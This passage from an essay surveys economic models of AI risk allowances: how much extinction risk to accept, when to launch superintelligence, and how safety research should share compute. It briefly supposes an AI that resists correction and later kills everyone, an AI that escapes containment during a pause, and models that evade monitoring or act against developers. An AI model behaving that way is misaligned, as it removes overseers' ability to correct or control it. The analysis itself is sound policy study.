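Jones assumes that growth stops when the AI is off, which overstates the case for running it. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024), an EA Forum post that extends the model, lets consumption grow by 2 percent a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. With γ close to 1, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With γ = 2 and a discount rate of 1 percent, a similar calculation implies that the AI should not be run at all. On a scale where a year of life today counts as 6, society's future is worth 667. Running the AI briefly adds benefits at a rate of 2.7 a year, but a 1 percent yearly risk of losing that future lowers its expected value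 by 6.7 a year.

Houlden also tests a six-month pause before society switches on an AI that brings 30 percent growth. Safety work during the pause lowers the AI's yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raises welfare, by up to 3.3 percent, only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the other cases, the loss from the delay outweighs the gain from added safety, and welfare falls by around 0.4 percent. A planner with a high γ runs the AI for only a few years anyway, so a slightly lower yearly risk adds little welfare.

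### Why added life keeps its value

AI might also cure diseases, and the value of a longer life doesn't shrink as people get richer. Hall and Jones use this in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* to explain why health care rose from 5.2 percent of American spending in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. In their basic model, lifetime welfare is life expectancy multiplied by welfare per year. Each further doubling of consumption adds less to welfare per year, but doubling life expectancy always doubles lifetime welfare. Someone who already owns two cars would rather have another year of life than a third car. When γ is above 1, the money value of a year of life therefore grows faster than consumption, at a rate that approaches γ times consumption growth. Hall and Jones project that the best share of spending to devote to health will probably pass 30 percent by mid-century.

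A planner who mainly expects AI to make people richer should use a risk allowance much faster early on than one who mainly expects it to save lives. With γ = 2, Jones's estimate of the value of life gives a utility function of u(c) = 7 − 1/c, where today's consumption is 1. A year of life is therefore worth 6 units of welfare today and can never be worth more than 7. If a unit of risk adds a fixed number of years of life, the welfare gain per unit of risk grows at a rate g that starts at about 0.3 percent a year and falls towards zero. With consumption growth of 2 percent and a discount rate of ρ = 1 percent, half the allowance then lasts 73 years. If a unit of risk instead raises consumption by a fixed percentage, half the allowance lasts only 23 years.

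Two things could weaken this result. First, Hall and Jones point out that medicine may also have diminishing returns. If it were impossible to live past 100, for example, health spending would stop rising at that point. They find that these returns have diminished only slowly so far. Second, their basic model counts every year of a life equally, although a person's 150th year may be worth less to them than their 50th.

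Longer lives also greatly increase the total risk that seems worth taking. In a second model, Jones considers a single decision to adopt AI permanently, with a one-off risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept.

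| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, even infinite consumption raises the welfare from a year of life only from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would eventually bring most of that gain anyway. Halving the death rate is worth far more. The planner discounts future welfare by 1 percent a year plus the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the total discount rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. This makes a constant stream of welfare a third more valuable, and the planner would accept a one-in-four risk to get it. This is why the cut-offs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are so close to 25 percent when deaths halve.

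When Jones lowers the discount rate until the future counts almost as much as the present, the results diverge further. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the planner accepts a risk of 3 percent if the death rate stays the same, but 91 percent if it halves. The 91 percent figure assumes a constant birth rate, so with fewer deaths the population grows faster forever. Jones also describes a world with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, where doubling life expectancy doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

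Both results come from counting the extra people alive at any time. If people who live twice as long have half as many children, the population stays the same size, and a planner who adds up everyone's welfare gains nothing from longer lives. Someone who instead cares about saving the people alive now would still want the cures soon.

Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and for them all the cut-offs should be lower. Jones also leaves safety research out of the model, but *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on it is worthwhile in most scenarios.

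### A much more cautious planner

Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question and get far lower cut-offs. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year as long as humans make the important decisions. If AI takes over those decisions, growth could rise to 30 percent if the AI shares human goals, but everyone dies immediately if it doesn't. The table uses a discount rate of 3 percent. The third column is a new calculation that keeps the same growth rates but uses Jones's estimate that a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

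| γ | Highest acceptable risk | With Jones's value of life | Earliest acceptable date if extinction is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | Anything below 100% | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 59% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner prefer γ = 1.5, and conclude that society should avoid building such an AI unless it is almost completely safe. But the figure of 0.28 percent also depends on their assumption that life is worth nothing at the level of consumption people need to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. With γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. People don't behave as though that were true, since they accept dangerous jobs for modestly higher pay. One could defend the figure by arguing that human extinction is much worse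 than the sum of the individual deaths. That is a reasonable moral view, but it is separate from the claim that γ is 1.5, and it accounts for most of the difference between 0.28 and 16 percent.

The date of the catastrophe matters in their model too. An AI might share human goals at first, but resist correction when circumstances change and kill everyone after 50 years. With γ = 1.5, the planner accepts a 1.2 percent chance of this, about four times the acceptable risk of immediate extinction. The planner accepts more risk because people would enjoy 50 years of rapid growth first, and because it discounts the years they would lose. But if the hazard rate keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never builds the AI.

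Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 0.2 percent raises the acceptable immediate risk from 45 to 88 percent if γ is 1, but lowers it from 0.28 to 0.08 percent if γ is 1.5. The lower rate makes the planner more patient, which gives more weight to the gains that keep growing when γ is 1. But when γ is 1.5, ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the same maximum welfare, so a more patient planner has less reason to gamble.

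### Does welfare really have a limit?

All the cautious results for γ above 1 assume that welfare has a ceiling, however much people consume. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) think this is right for a fixed set of goods but perhaps wrong for an economy that keeps inventing new ones. Their example is the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836. More of the goods available then would not have helped him. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell similarly argues that a typical person would be worse off with unlimited quantities of everything on sale in London in 1500 than with a large enough quantity of what was on sale there in 2025. If new goods keep raising the ceiling, Jones's maximum of 7 applies only to the goods that exist now.

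Trammell and Jones try to measure how much welfare has grown by looking at how much extra pay people demand for dangerous work. This gives the value of a statistical life, which equals a person's remaining lifetime welfare divided by the welfare from one more dollar. The welfare from a dollar changes at the discount rate minus the interest rate, because people save until a dollar now and a dollar plus interest later are worth the same to them. The growth rate of lifetime welfare is therefore

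growth in the value of a statistical life + ρ − interest rate.

For the United States between 1940 and 2024, this comes to 6.0 + 1 − 4.7, or 2.3 percent a year, so lifetime welfare was almost seven times as high in 2024 as in 1940. Under the usual method, with a fixed utility function, it only about doubled.

The same data give a rough estimate of g. After adjusting for inflation, Trammell and Jones find that the welfare from an extra dollar has hardly changed since 1940, while consumption has grown by about 2 percent a year. A given percentage gain in consumption has therefore become about 2 percent more valuable each year. If that continued, g would exceed a discount rate of 1 percent, and a planner without an end date would keep postponing the risk.

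This evidence is too fragile to settle the matter. If the right interest rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on US Treasury bills, lifetime welfare has fallen by more than half since 1940. The value of a percentage gain then falls by about 1 percent a year, and risk spending should fall by 2 percent a year. Even in the main estimate, all of the improvement came before 1980, and welfare then fell by 0.5 percent a year until 2024. That decline is hard to believe, because the internet and the mobile phone arrived in those decades, and it suggests that the method misses something. Still, the objection seems sound, and it makes front-loading less attractive than γ = 2 implies.

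New goods could also slow the shift towards health spending that Hall and Jones predict. Trammell argues that standard models overstate how far growth will lead people to prefer other things to consumption (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods*, 2023).

### Who gets the gains

These calculations assume that AI raises everyone's consumption by the same percentage, which it may not do. With γ = 2, the value of a 10 percent rise in consumption is inversely proportional to a person's current consumption, so it is worth ten times as much to someone who consumes a tenth of the average as to the average person. Jones notes that poor people should therefore be more willing to gamble. By the stopping rule with γ = 2 and a hazard of 1 percent a year, someone who consumes half the US average should want the AI to run for 11 years, at a total risk of 11 percent, while someone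 who consumes twice the average should want it to stay off.

The poorer person should accept that gamble only if the growth reaches them. If the AI's owners keep most of the gains, the people who would benefit most from growth face the same risk of extinction but gain very little. A planner who assumes equal shares will then approve risks that are not worth taking for most of the population.

Who receives the gains also affects the timing. If they go to people whose consumption would otherwise stay the same, the value of the gains doesn't fall over time, and in the example with γ = 2, risk spending should fall by 1 percent a year instead of 3. If poverty is disappearing for other reasons, the gains to the poor are largest now, and the society should take more of the risk early. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off brings forward the best date for launching superintelligence.

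Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will decide for everyone, and that such people seem unusually willing to take existential risks. They suggest that a γ below 1 may better describe these people's choices. A decision-maker with γ = 0.7 would accept almost any risk for 30 percent growth, and so would want a far larger allowance than most people. But if the allowance were held fixed, consumption grew by 2 percent a year and ρ were 1 percent, the same person would take 173 years to use half of the allowance, because they would expect the gains to be worth more later.

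## When risk per unit of progress falls with time

The same advance in AI may be safer to make in 2040 than in 2030, because researchers will probably understand AI systems better by then. Suppose that h, the hazard per unit of progress, falls at a constant rate δ regardless of what anyone does. (This δ is not the pure time preference in the British government's formula.) In practice, much of the fall would depend on safety research that needs funding.

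Whether falling risk per unit of progress is a reason to save the allowance for later depends on how long the benefits of progress last and how quickly they diminish. The two derivations below apply Hotelling's reasoning directly. Both limit total risk but don't count the catastrophe itself as a loss.

### Benefits that stop when progress stops

Some benefits last only as long as progress continues. A defence against this year's hacking tools, for example, is worth little once attackers have found new ones. Let a(t) be the amount of progress in year t. It uses r(t) = h₀e^(−δt)a(t) of the allowance, where h₀ is today's hazard per unit. If the marginal benefit of progress is proportional to a^(−η), the best path satisfies

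e^(−ρt) a(t)^(−η) = λh₀e^(−δt).

The left side is the discounted benefit of the last unit of progress in year t, and the right side is the risk it uses, priced at the scarcity rent λ. For the two sides to stay equal, progress must change at a rate of

(δ − ρ)/η

a year. Risk spending is progress multiplied by a hazard that falls at δ, so it changes at a rate of

(δ − ρ)/η − δ = ((1 − η)δ − ρ)/η.

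The table uses a discount rate of 3 percent and a hazard that falls by 10 percent a year.

| η | Yearly change in progress | Yearly change in risk spending | Half the allowance gone after | Same, if the hazard didn't fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +8.8% | −1.3% | 55 years | 18 years |
| 1 | +7% | −3% | 23 years | 23 years |
| 2 | +3.5% | −6.5% | 11 years | 46 years |
| 3 | +2.3% | −7.7% | 9 years | 69 years |

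The society defers progress in every row, but it doesn't always defer risk. With η = 1, the falling hazard doesn't change the risk schedule. After 23 years the society takes half as much risk per year as at the start and makes five times as much progress.

A unit of risk yields more progress later, which is a reason to save it. But people will then have so much progress each year that a little more is worth less to them, which is a reason to use the risk now. If the hazard halves, a unit of risk yields twice as much progress. With η = 1, each unit of that progress is worth half as much, so the two effects cancel. With η = 2, it is worth only a quarter as much, so the society should take its risks earlier than it would if AI never became safer. With η below 1, it is worth more than half as much, so the society saves more of its allowance. With η below 0.7, in this example, the society would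 keep postponing some of the risk forever unless there were an end date.

A falling hazard affects the risk schedule in the same way as benefits that grow at a rate g = (1 − η)δ. So anyone who argues that we should take the risk later because AI will be safer then is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that η is below 1.

### Benefits that last

A cure for a disease keeps its value after research stops. Now suppose the yearly benefit is B(A), where A is the total progress so far. One more unit of progress then adds B′(A) to the benefit of every later year.

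Delaying a unit of progress by a year loses that year's benefits. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a permanent benefit is worth 33 times its yearly value, so the delay loses 3 percent of the unit's total value. In general, it loses a fraction ρ, the discount rate. The delay also reduces the unit's risk by a fraction δ. A unit is worth making only if its value is at least that of the risk allowance it uses. So if δ is no higher than ρ, the value of the allowance saved never exceeds the value lost, and the society should use its whole allowance at once.

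If δ is higher than ρ, some delay pays. On the best path, the benefit lost by delaying the last unit equals the value of the risk saved:

B′(A(t)) = λδh₀e^(−(δ − ρ)t).

If B′ is proportional to A^(−η), total progress to date grows at (δ − ρ)/η a year. In the earlier case, each year's new progress grew at this rate.

A society that starts with no AI should still make some progress immediately, because the first units of progress are so valuable. With η = 1, it uses a fraction ρ/δ of its allowance on the first day, which is 30 percent if ρ is 3 percent and δ is 10 percent. It then uses the other 70 percent at a rate that falls by 3 percent a year, so the allowance never runs out, though half of it is gone after 11 years.

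A society that already has advanced AI may do better to pause progress for a while. Suppose its risk allowance is just enough to double its present AI capability at today's hazard per unit of progress. With the same rates, it should pause for 8.5 years, until the hazard per unit has fallen to 43 percent of today's, and then let capability grow by 7 percent a year. If the hazard fell by only 3 percent a year, the same society should double its capability immediately.

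The discount rate therefore matters even more here than in the basic model. If the hazard falls by 4 percent a year, a planner with a discount rate of 5 percent uses the whole risk allowance at once, while one with a rate of 1 percent may wait for years. In reality, even the impatient planner would have reason to take smaller steps and learn from each.

### When to take a single leap

Building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, may be more like one large gamble than steady progress. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which Binder posted on the EA Forum in 2021, is about when to take that gamble. In the model, a successful launch produces an AI that protects humanity from all other dangers, while a failed one kills everyone. Until the launch, humanity faces a background risk of extinction from causes such as nuclear war.

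Waiting makes the launch safer but exposes humanity to the background hazard for longer. Binder's rule is to wait until the proportional yearly gain in the launch's chance of success has fallen to the level of the background hazard. If p is the risk of the launch, which falls at δ, and b is the background hazard, the rule is

δp/(1 − p) = b, or p = b/(b + δ).

Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent today and falls at 10 percent a year, and the background hazard is 1 percent a year. The society should launch after 7.9 years, when the launch risk is 9.1 percent. Its total chance of extinction, including the years of waiting, is then 16 percent, compared with 20 percent if it launches today. The rule doesn't include a discount rate because the only aim is human survival.

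A limit on AI risk alone can conflict with this aim. If the society refused any launch risk above 5 percent, it would have to wait 13.9 years. The launch would be safer, but six more years of background danger would raise the total extinction risk to 17.3 percent.

The answer depends heavily on the background hazard, b. If b is 0.1 percent a year, the society should wait about 30 years, until the launch risk is 1 percent. Binder points out that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it thinks it has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, it will accept a launch risk of 9.1 percent, when 1 percent would be right for humanity. Publishing a new safety technique could then do harm. If the technique cuts the launch risk from 12 to 8 percent, the government will launch when it would otherwise have waited.

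### Waiting times for people alive today

Bostrom uses a similar model but maximises the life expectancy of people who are already alive. A successful launch cuts their death rate from m₀ = 1/40 to m₁ = 1/1,400 a year, and a failed one kills everyone. The risk of failure falls as safety research advances. Bostrom's formula for the best date means that people should launch as soon as the risk is down to

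p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + δ).

This is almost Binder's rule, but with an individual's yearly chance of death in place of humanity's yearly chance of extinction. An individual's chance of death is perhaps 25 times as high, so people accept a much riskier launch. The last column of the table, calculated here from the formula, gives the risk at which they should stop waiting.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Wait if the risk is now 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% | Launch once the risk is down to |
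|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 31 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Bostrom's paper caught the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

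The waits are longest when safety improves at a moderate or slow pace. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. If it barely improves, waiting has little benefit unless the initial risk is extreme, and more people die of old age and disease in the meantime.

Discounting lengthens the waits in this version of the model, because most of the extra life comes long after the years a failed launch would take away. If the risk of a launch starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 percent raises the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the same discount rate raises the wait from zero to 29 years.

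A better life after the launch has the opposite effect. If life would be twice as good, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7, and if it would be ten times as good, to 4.1. But even an infinitely better life would still mean waiting 3.6 years, because people would want to improve their chance of living to see it. A large improvement also makes impatience a reason to launch sooner. If life would be ten times as good, raising the discount rate from zero to 3 percent cuts the wait from 9.1 years to 4.1.

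Bostrom also allows for people who value each extra year of life less than the one before. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, although the flip leaves their life expectancy unchanged. When he uses studies of health choices to set how fast extra years lose value, the 6.7 years in the example with a doubled quality of life become 8.4.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

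So far δ has been constant, but Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once developers have built an AI capable enough to launch. Researchers can then test the real system and use it in their research, instead of studying weaker systems and guessing which findings will carry over. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the pace before the AI was built, and finally very slow progress as researchers run out of easier problems.

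The table shows when people should launch a finished system with a 10 percent launch risk. While that risk is falling at 90 percent a year, they should hold the system back, because they can soon get the risk down to about 1 percent. Once the pace drops to 10 percent a year, they should launch, because the 10 percent risk is already below 19 percent, the level at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

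Bostrom therefore usually finds that the best pause after the system exists lasts a few months or years. In many scenarios it is also best to build the system sooner than developers otherwise would, a combination he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because the fast safety work can then begin sooner.

The advice depends on a large burst of safety progress at the end, which Bostrom assumes rather than estimates from data. It also depends on keeping the finished system contained during the pause, because a system that might escape or be stolen by spies adds state risk every month. A society that rushes to build the system uses much of its risk allowance on transition risk before it knows how little risk the last stretch will add.

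The pause should also be shorter if nearly finished systems make war or biological attacks more likely, and longer if medicine begins to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a 90 percent fall in age-related decline within five years. A 50-year delay would then expose people to about as much risk of death as a delay of less than ten years does now. People can also use safety tests instead of a fixed launch date, launching early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

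Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may refuse a later one that matters more. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance explosively once it ends. A short pause may also turn into a permanent ban.

### Whose lives count

The critics mostly attack the choice to count only people alive today. Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of using it as a "deniability clause" that lets him argue for speed while disowning the recommendation. Haggstrom also objects that the model measures how long and how well people live but largely ignores what they want. Many people would refuse to accept any sizeable risk of extinction for the chance to live a thousand years. Haggstrom thinks developers should get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

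In the comments on Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit similarly points out that existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that the paper considers people's concern for their families, and that their wish for their parents to live longer is a reason to move sooner. This answers only part of the objection, since a grandparent's early death is a different kind of loss from the end of the family line. Another critic, who posts as habryka, says that the same reasoning would have justified every earlier generation in staking humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality.

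One commenter tested how much these objections matter. Suppose people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they should wait 11 years instead of 8 months. Their remaining life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by the formula the launch risk would fall from 19 percent to about 6 percent. So even if one accepts the rest of the model, a fairly small concern for later generations overturns the case for hurrying.

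Someone else defended Bostrom's focus by arguing that most people care little about distant descendants, since they have fewer children than ever and politicians mostly argue about the interests of the living. But anyone willing to give up a tenth of an enormously lengthened life for those descendants would prefer the longer wait, even if they cared less about the future than the present.

Another commenter compared a launch at 97 percent risk to killing 97 percent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance. Another objection was that people who count only the living will put off the launch every year, because each year's population will again prefer to wait. The formula avoids this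 problem because the risk at which people should launch stays the same, while the actual risk gets closer to it every year. Bostrom does worry that real decision-makers could keep postponing if they were always people young and healthy enough to wait.

Both sides' answers would change if medicine could extend life without superintelligence. Several commenters suggested biotechnology or cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer.

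### What counts as a unit of progress

All these results assume that a planner can measure progress or safety. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems become and put safeguards in place before each step up. Such limits need a common scale. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower score is better.

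Perplexity has some advantages. Benchmark tests go out of date within months, and computing power misses improvements in how efficiently companies use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such measure and quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than computing power alone, though perhaps not exactly right for pacing. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.)

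Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with three objections. Companies first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that perplexity depends only on pretraining. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity, but their scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability are 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a better perplexity than o3 but a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

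Kaplan also objects that companies could respond by changing their training so that perplexity looks worse while the model stays just as capable. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to reduce risk could therefore steer companies towards progress with a higher hazard per unit. Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

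The scale used to measure progress affects the hazard per unit of progress as well as how a risk allowance is enforced. The step from GPT-4o to o1 was almost no progress when measured by perplexity, so any risk it carried would make the hazard per unit enormous. On Anthropic's index, the same step was 15.5 points, and the hazard per unit could be ordinary.

The hazard per unit of progress can fall even when nothing has become safer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on an index combining many benchmarks became 90 percent faster in April 2024. On METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, progress became 40 percent faster that October. If the hazard per year stayed the same throughout, the hazard per index point fell by 47 percent and the hazard per unit of time horizon fell by 29 percent, because each unit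 of progress took less time.

The time horizon also shows why the form of a scale matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so going from one hour to two counts as the same amount of progress as going from ten hours to twenty. Measured in hours, the second step would be ten times as large. Both scales are valid, but δ can be positive on one and negative on the other. If a planner switches scales, the best path stays the same only if they also restate the benefits on the new scale.

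### Is the hazard per unit falling?

Nobody has directly measured risk per unit of progress, and there are reasons to doubt that it falls steadily. The 2022 paper *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that systems like GPT-3 were not capable enough to be a significant existential risk. The earliest units of progress therefore carried almost no risk, and later ones must carry more if AI is to become dangerous at all. In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the logarithm of perplexity and GPT-4 about 0.91. He also reports that Pachocki saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8. If so, equal steps on this scale are not equally dangerous. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's models also attributed their low risk mainly to limited capabilities rather than better safeguards.

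The hazard per unit of progress probably depends on both the date and the level of capability. Suppose each unit of progress makes the next one 15 percent more dangerous, while each year of learning makes every unit 10 percent less dangerous. If a society advances by one unit a year, the hazard per unit rises by about 5 percent a year. At half that speed, it falls by about 2.5 percent a year. Whether waiting makes progress safer would then depend on how fast the society advances.

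A constant δ may also be too optimistic in the long run. It implies that researchers can cut a risk from 2 to 1 percent as quickly as from 50 to 25 percent, but the last problems may be the hardest.

A planner who merely assumes that the hazard is falling could break the limit without noticing. Suppose the society that pauses for 8.5 years expects the hazard to fall by 10 percent a year, but it doesn't fall at all. If the society calculates the risk of each step from the expected hazard, then ten years after it resumes it will have recorded 26 percent of its allowance as used, when it has actually used all of it.

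## Safety research that makes later progress less risky

The previous section assumed that the hazard per unit of progress falls on its own. In practice, lowering it takes work, and AI companies do that work largely with the same chips they use to serve customers and build stronger models. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* works out how a company could divide those chips when safety research makes all later progress less dangerous.

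### Safety knowledge as a stock

The model covers a takeoff like the one in the AI Futures Project's example. At full speed, a company puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 45 percent into serving customers and 5 percent into safety research. The total doubles every six months. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, about how to align models, look inside them and test them. In the notation used so far, monthly risk spending is

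r = (s + ha)e^(−S).

Here s is the state hazard, h is the hazard per unit of progress, and a is the month's progress. Both s and h rise steeply as models become more capable, and knowledge reduces them by the same factor. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later hazard. In the basic version, knowledge never goes out of date, so whatever researchers learn from today's model also protects against every later one.

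Safety research gets diminishing returns from extra chips. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, because the company learns from the models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of chips. Moving every chip to safety research raises that share twentyfold but makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent, the AI Futures Project's estimates without and with regulation. This implies that research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard in a month and 64 percent in a year, compared with 10 percent a year in many of the previous section's examples. Nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes, so the figure depends on one group's judgment of what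 regulation could achieve and on Gan's choice to treat that regulation as a pause.

### How knowledge stretches an allowance

When S rises, each later step uses less of the risk allowance, so the remaining allowance covers e^S times as much progress. With Gan's numbers, a month of safety research at the usual share increases the progress it covers by 9 percent, and a year with every chip on safety multiplies it by 17.

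If a society always uses its whole allowance, safety research lets it make more progress for the same total risk. The total falls only if the society leaves some of the allowance unused, or if progress stops at a fixed point, as it does in Gan's model.

In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), the value of one more unit of knowledge equals the cumulative hazard still ahead, because the knowledge reduces all of that hazard by the same proportion. The result also holds for a fixed allowance, where the hazard still ahead on the best path equals the allowance left. Another unit of knowledge is therefore worth the scarcity rent multiplied by the allowance left. In the earlier example with a 10 percent limit and a starting rent of $46 billion per 0.001 of hazard, a discovery that cuts all later hazard by 1 percent is worth about $48 billion today.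 If researchers make the discovery 23 years later, when half the allowance is gone, it is worth half as much in present value.

Safety research is therefore most valuable before the dangerous period, which comes very late in Gan's scenario. At full speed, the hazard starts at only 0.0047 a month but grows about 250-fold, and three quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months. Knowledge gained in month 15 can still protect against most of the danger, but hardly any time is left by then to gain it.

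### Learning first

Gan's regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed the joint ceiling of 0.0492 a month and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline represents a rival who could catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard alone would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it almost six times. Even with every chip used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months.

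The takeoff may last 30 months, so this looks feasible. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even spending all 30 months on safety research would not be enough, and no policy can meet both commitments.

Gan proposes a policy called "learn-then-replay". For the first year, the company puts all its chips into safety research and its models get no more capable. It then follows the capabilities path it would have taken at full speed, exactly 12 months late. Because the company has four times as many chips as it had a year earlier, research that would have taken half of the earlier supply now takes an eighth of the current one, and the rest can go to safety.

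Both promises hold under this policy as long as research productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. At that lower bound the risk is 8 percent, the figure given earlier, and at the assumed productivity it is 2 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services because they get nothing until month 30. A regulator who is sure that research is at least as productive as assumed can choose a version with 7.5 months of initial learning, under which customers lose 4.1 percent and the risk is 8 percent.

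The results depend on early knowledge staying useful. If half of it is lost as models advance through the takeoff, learn-then-replay needs research to be slightly more productive than Gan assumes. The level of danger matters less. When Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, lowering the ceiling to match, the 0.57 and 0.69 bounds stayed the same.

### A monthly ceiling is not a total

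Neither of the regulator's promises fixes the total lifetime risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent risk. Gan also simulates a company that goes at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows just enough to stay under it and moves the freed chips to safety research. With the same ceiling and the same year of delay, this company's total risk is 64.5 percent. It accumulates about 50 times as much hazard as learn-then-replay does when safety research is equally productive. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, the company spends years at dangerous levels of capability, and its total risk reaches 95 percent or more.

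Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the probability of catastrophe directly, but doesn't work one out. The simplest case follows from the paper's formulas. Suppose the company learns for τ months with every chip on safety, then replays the full-speed path with the usual 5 percent for safety. If it gains m units of knowledge a month while learning, the total is

H = H₀e^(−mτ) + (0.00235/m)(1 − e^(−mτ)),

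where H₀ is the cumulative hazard at full speed. The last term is the risk from running the current model while researchers learn. At the assumed productivity, H₀ is 1.386 and m is 0.236. At half that productivity, H₀ rises to 2.74, because the company also learns less during the takeoff itself.

| Limit on total risk | Initial learning needed at the assumed productivity | At half that productivity |
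|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.3 months | 14.5 months |
| 20% | 7.9 months | 22.0 months |
| 10% | 11.3 months | 29.4 months |
| 5% | 14.9 months | 37.9 months |

With at most 12 months of delay, the company can stay within a 10 percent risk limit if safety research is as productive as assumed, but it can't stay within even a 40 percent limit if research is half as productive. Putting the spare chips into safety during the replay lowers the risk a great deal. By the same method, a year of learning followed by such a replay leaves a total risk of about 22 percent if research is half as productive as assumed.

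That would satisfy a 40 percent limit, although no policy could stay under Gan's monthly ceiling in the same circumstances. The hazard would briefly reach about 0.18 a month at the end, nearly four times the ceiling. A society with a fixed total can save its allowance for a short, dangerous stretch and get through it quickly, whereas a monthly ceiling would force it to slow down where each extra month is most dangerous.

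The company cannot keep the total risk below about 1 percent, however long it spends learning first, because the current model is slightly dangerous while researchers study it.

### An early pause or a late one

If a company can pause only once, the best date depends on how much danger lies ahead and how dangerous its current model is. Let Z be the hazard still ahead and w the current hazard of standing still. A short pause then saves about

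mZ − w

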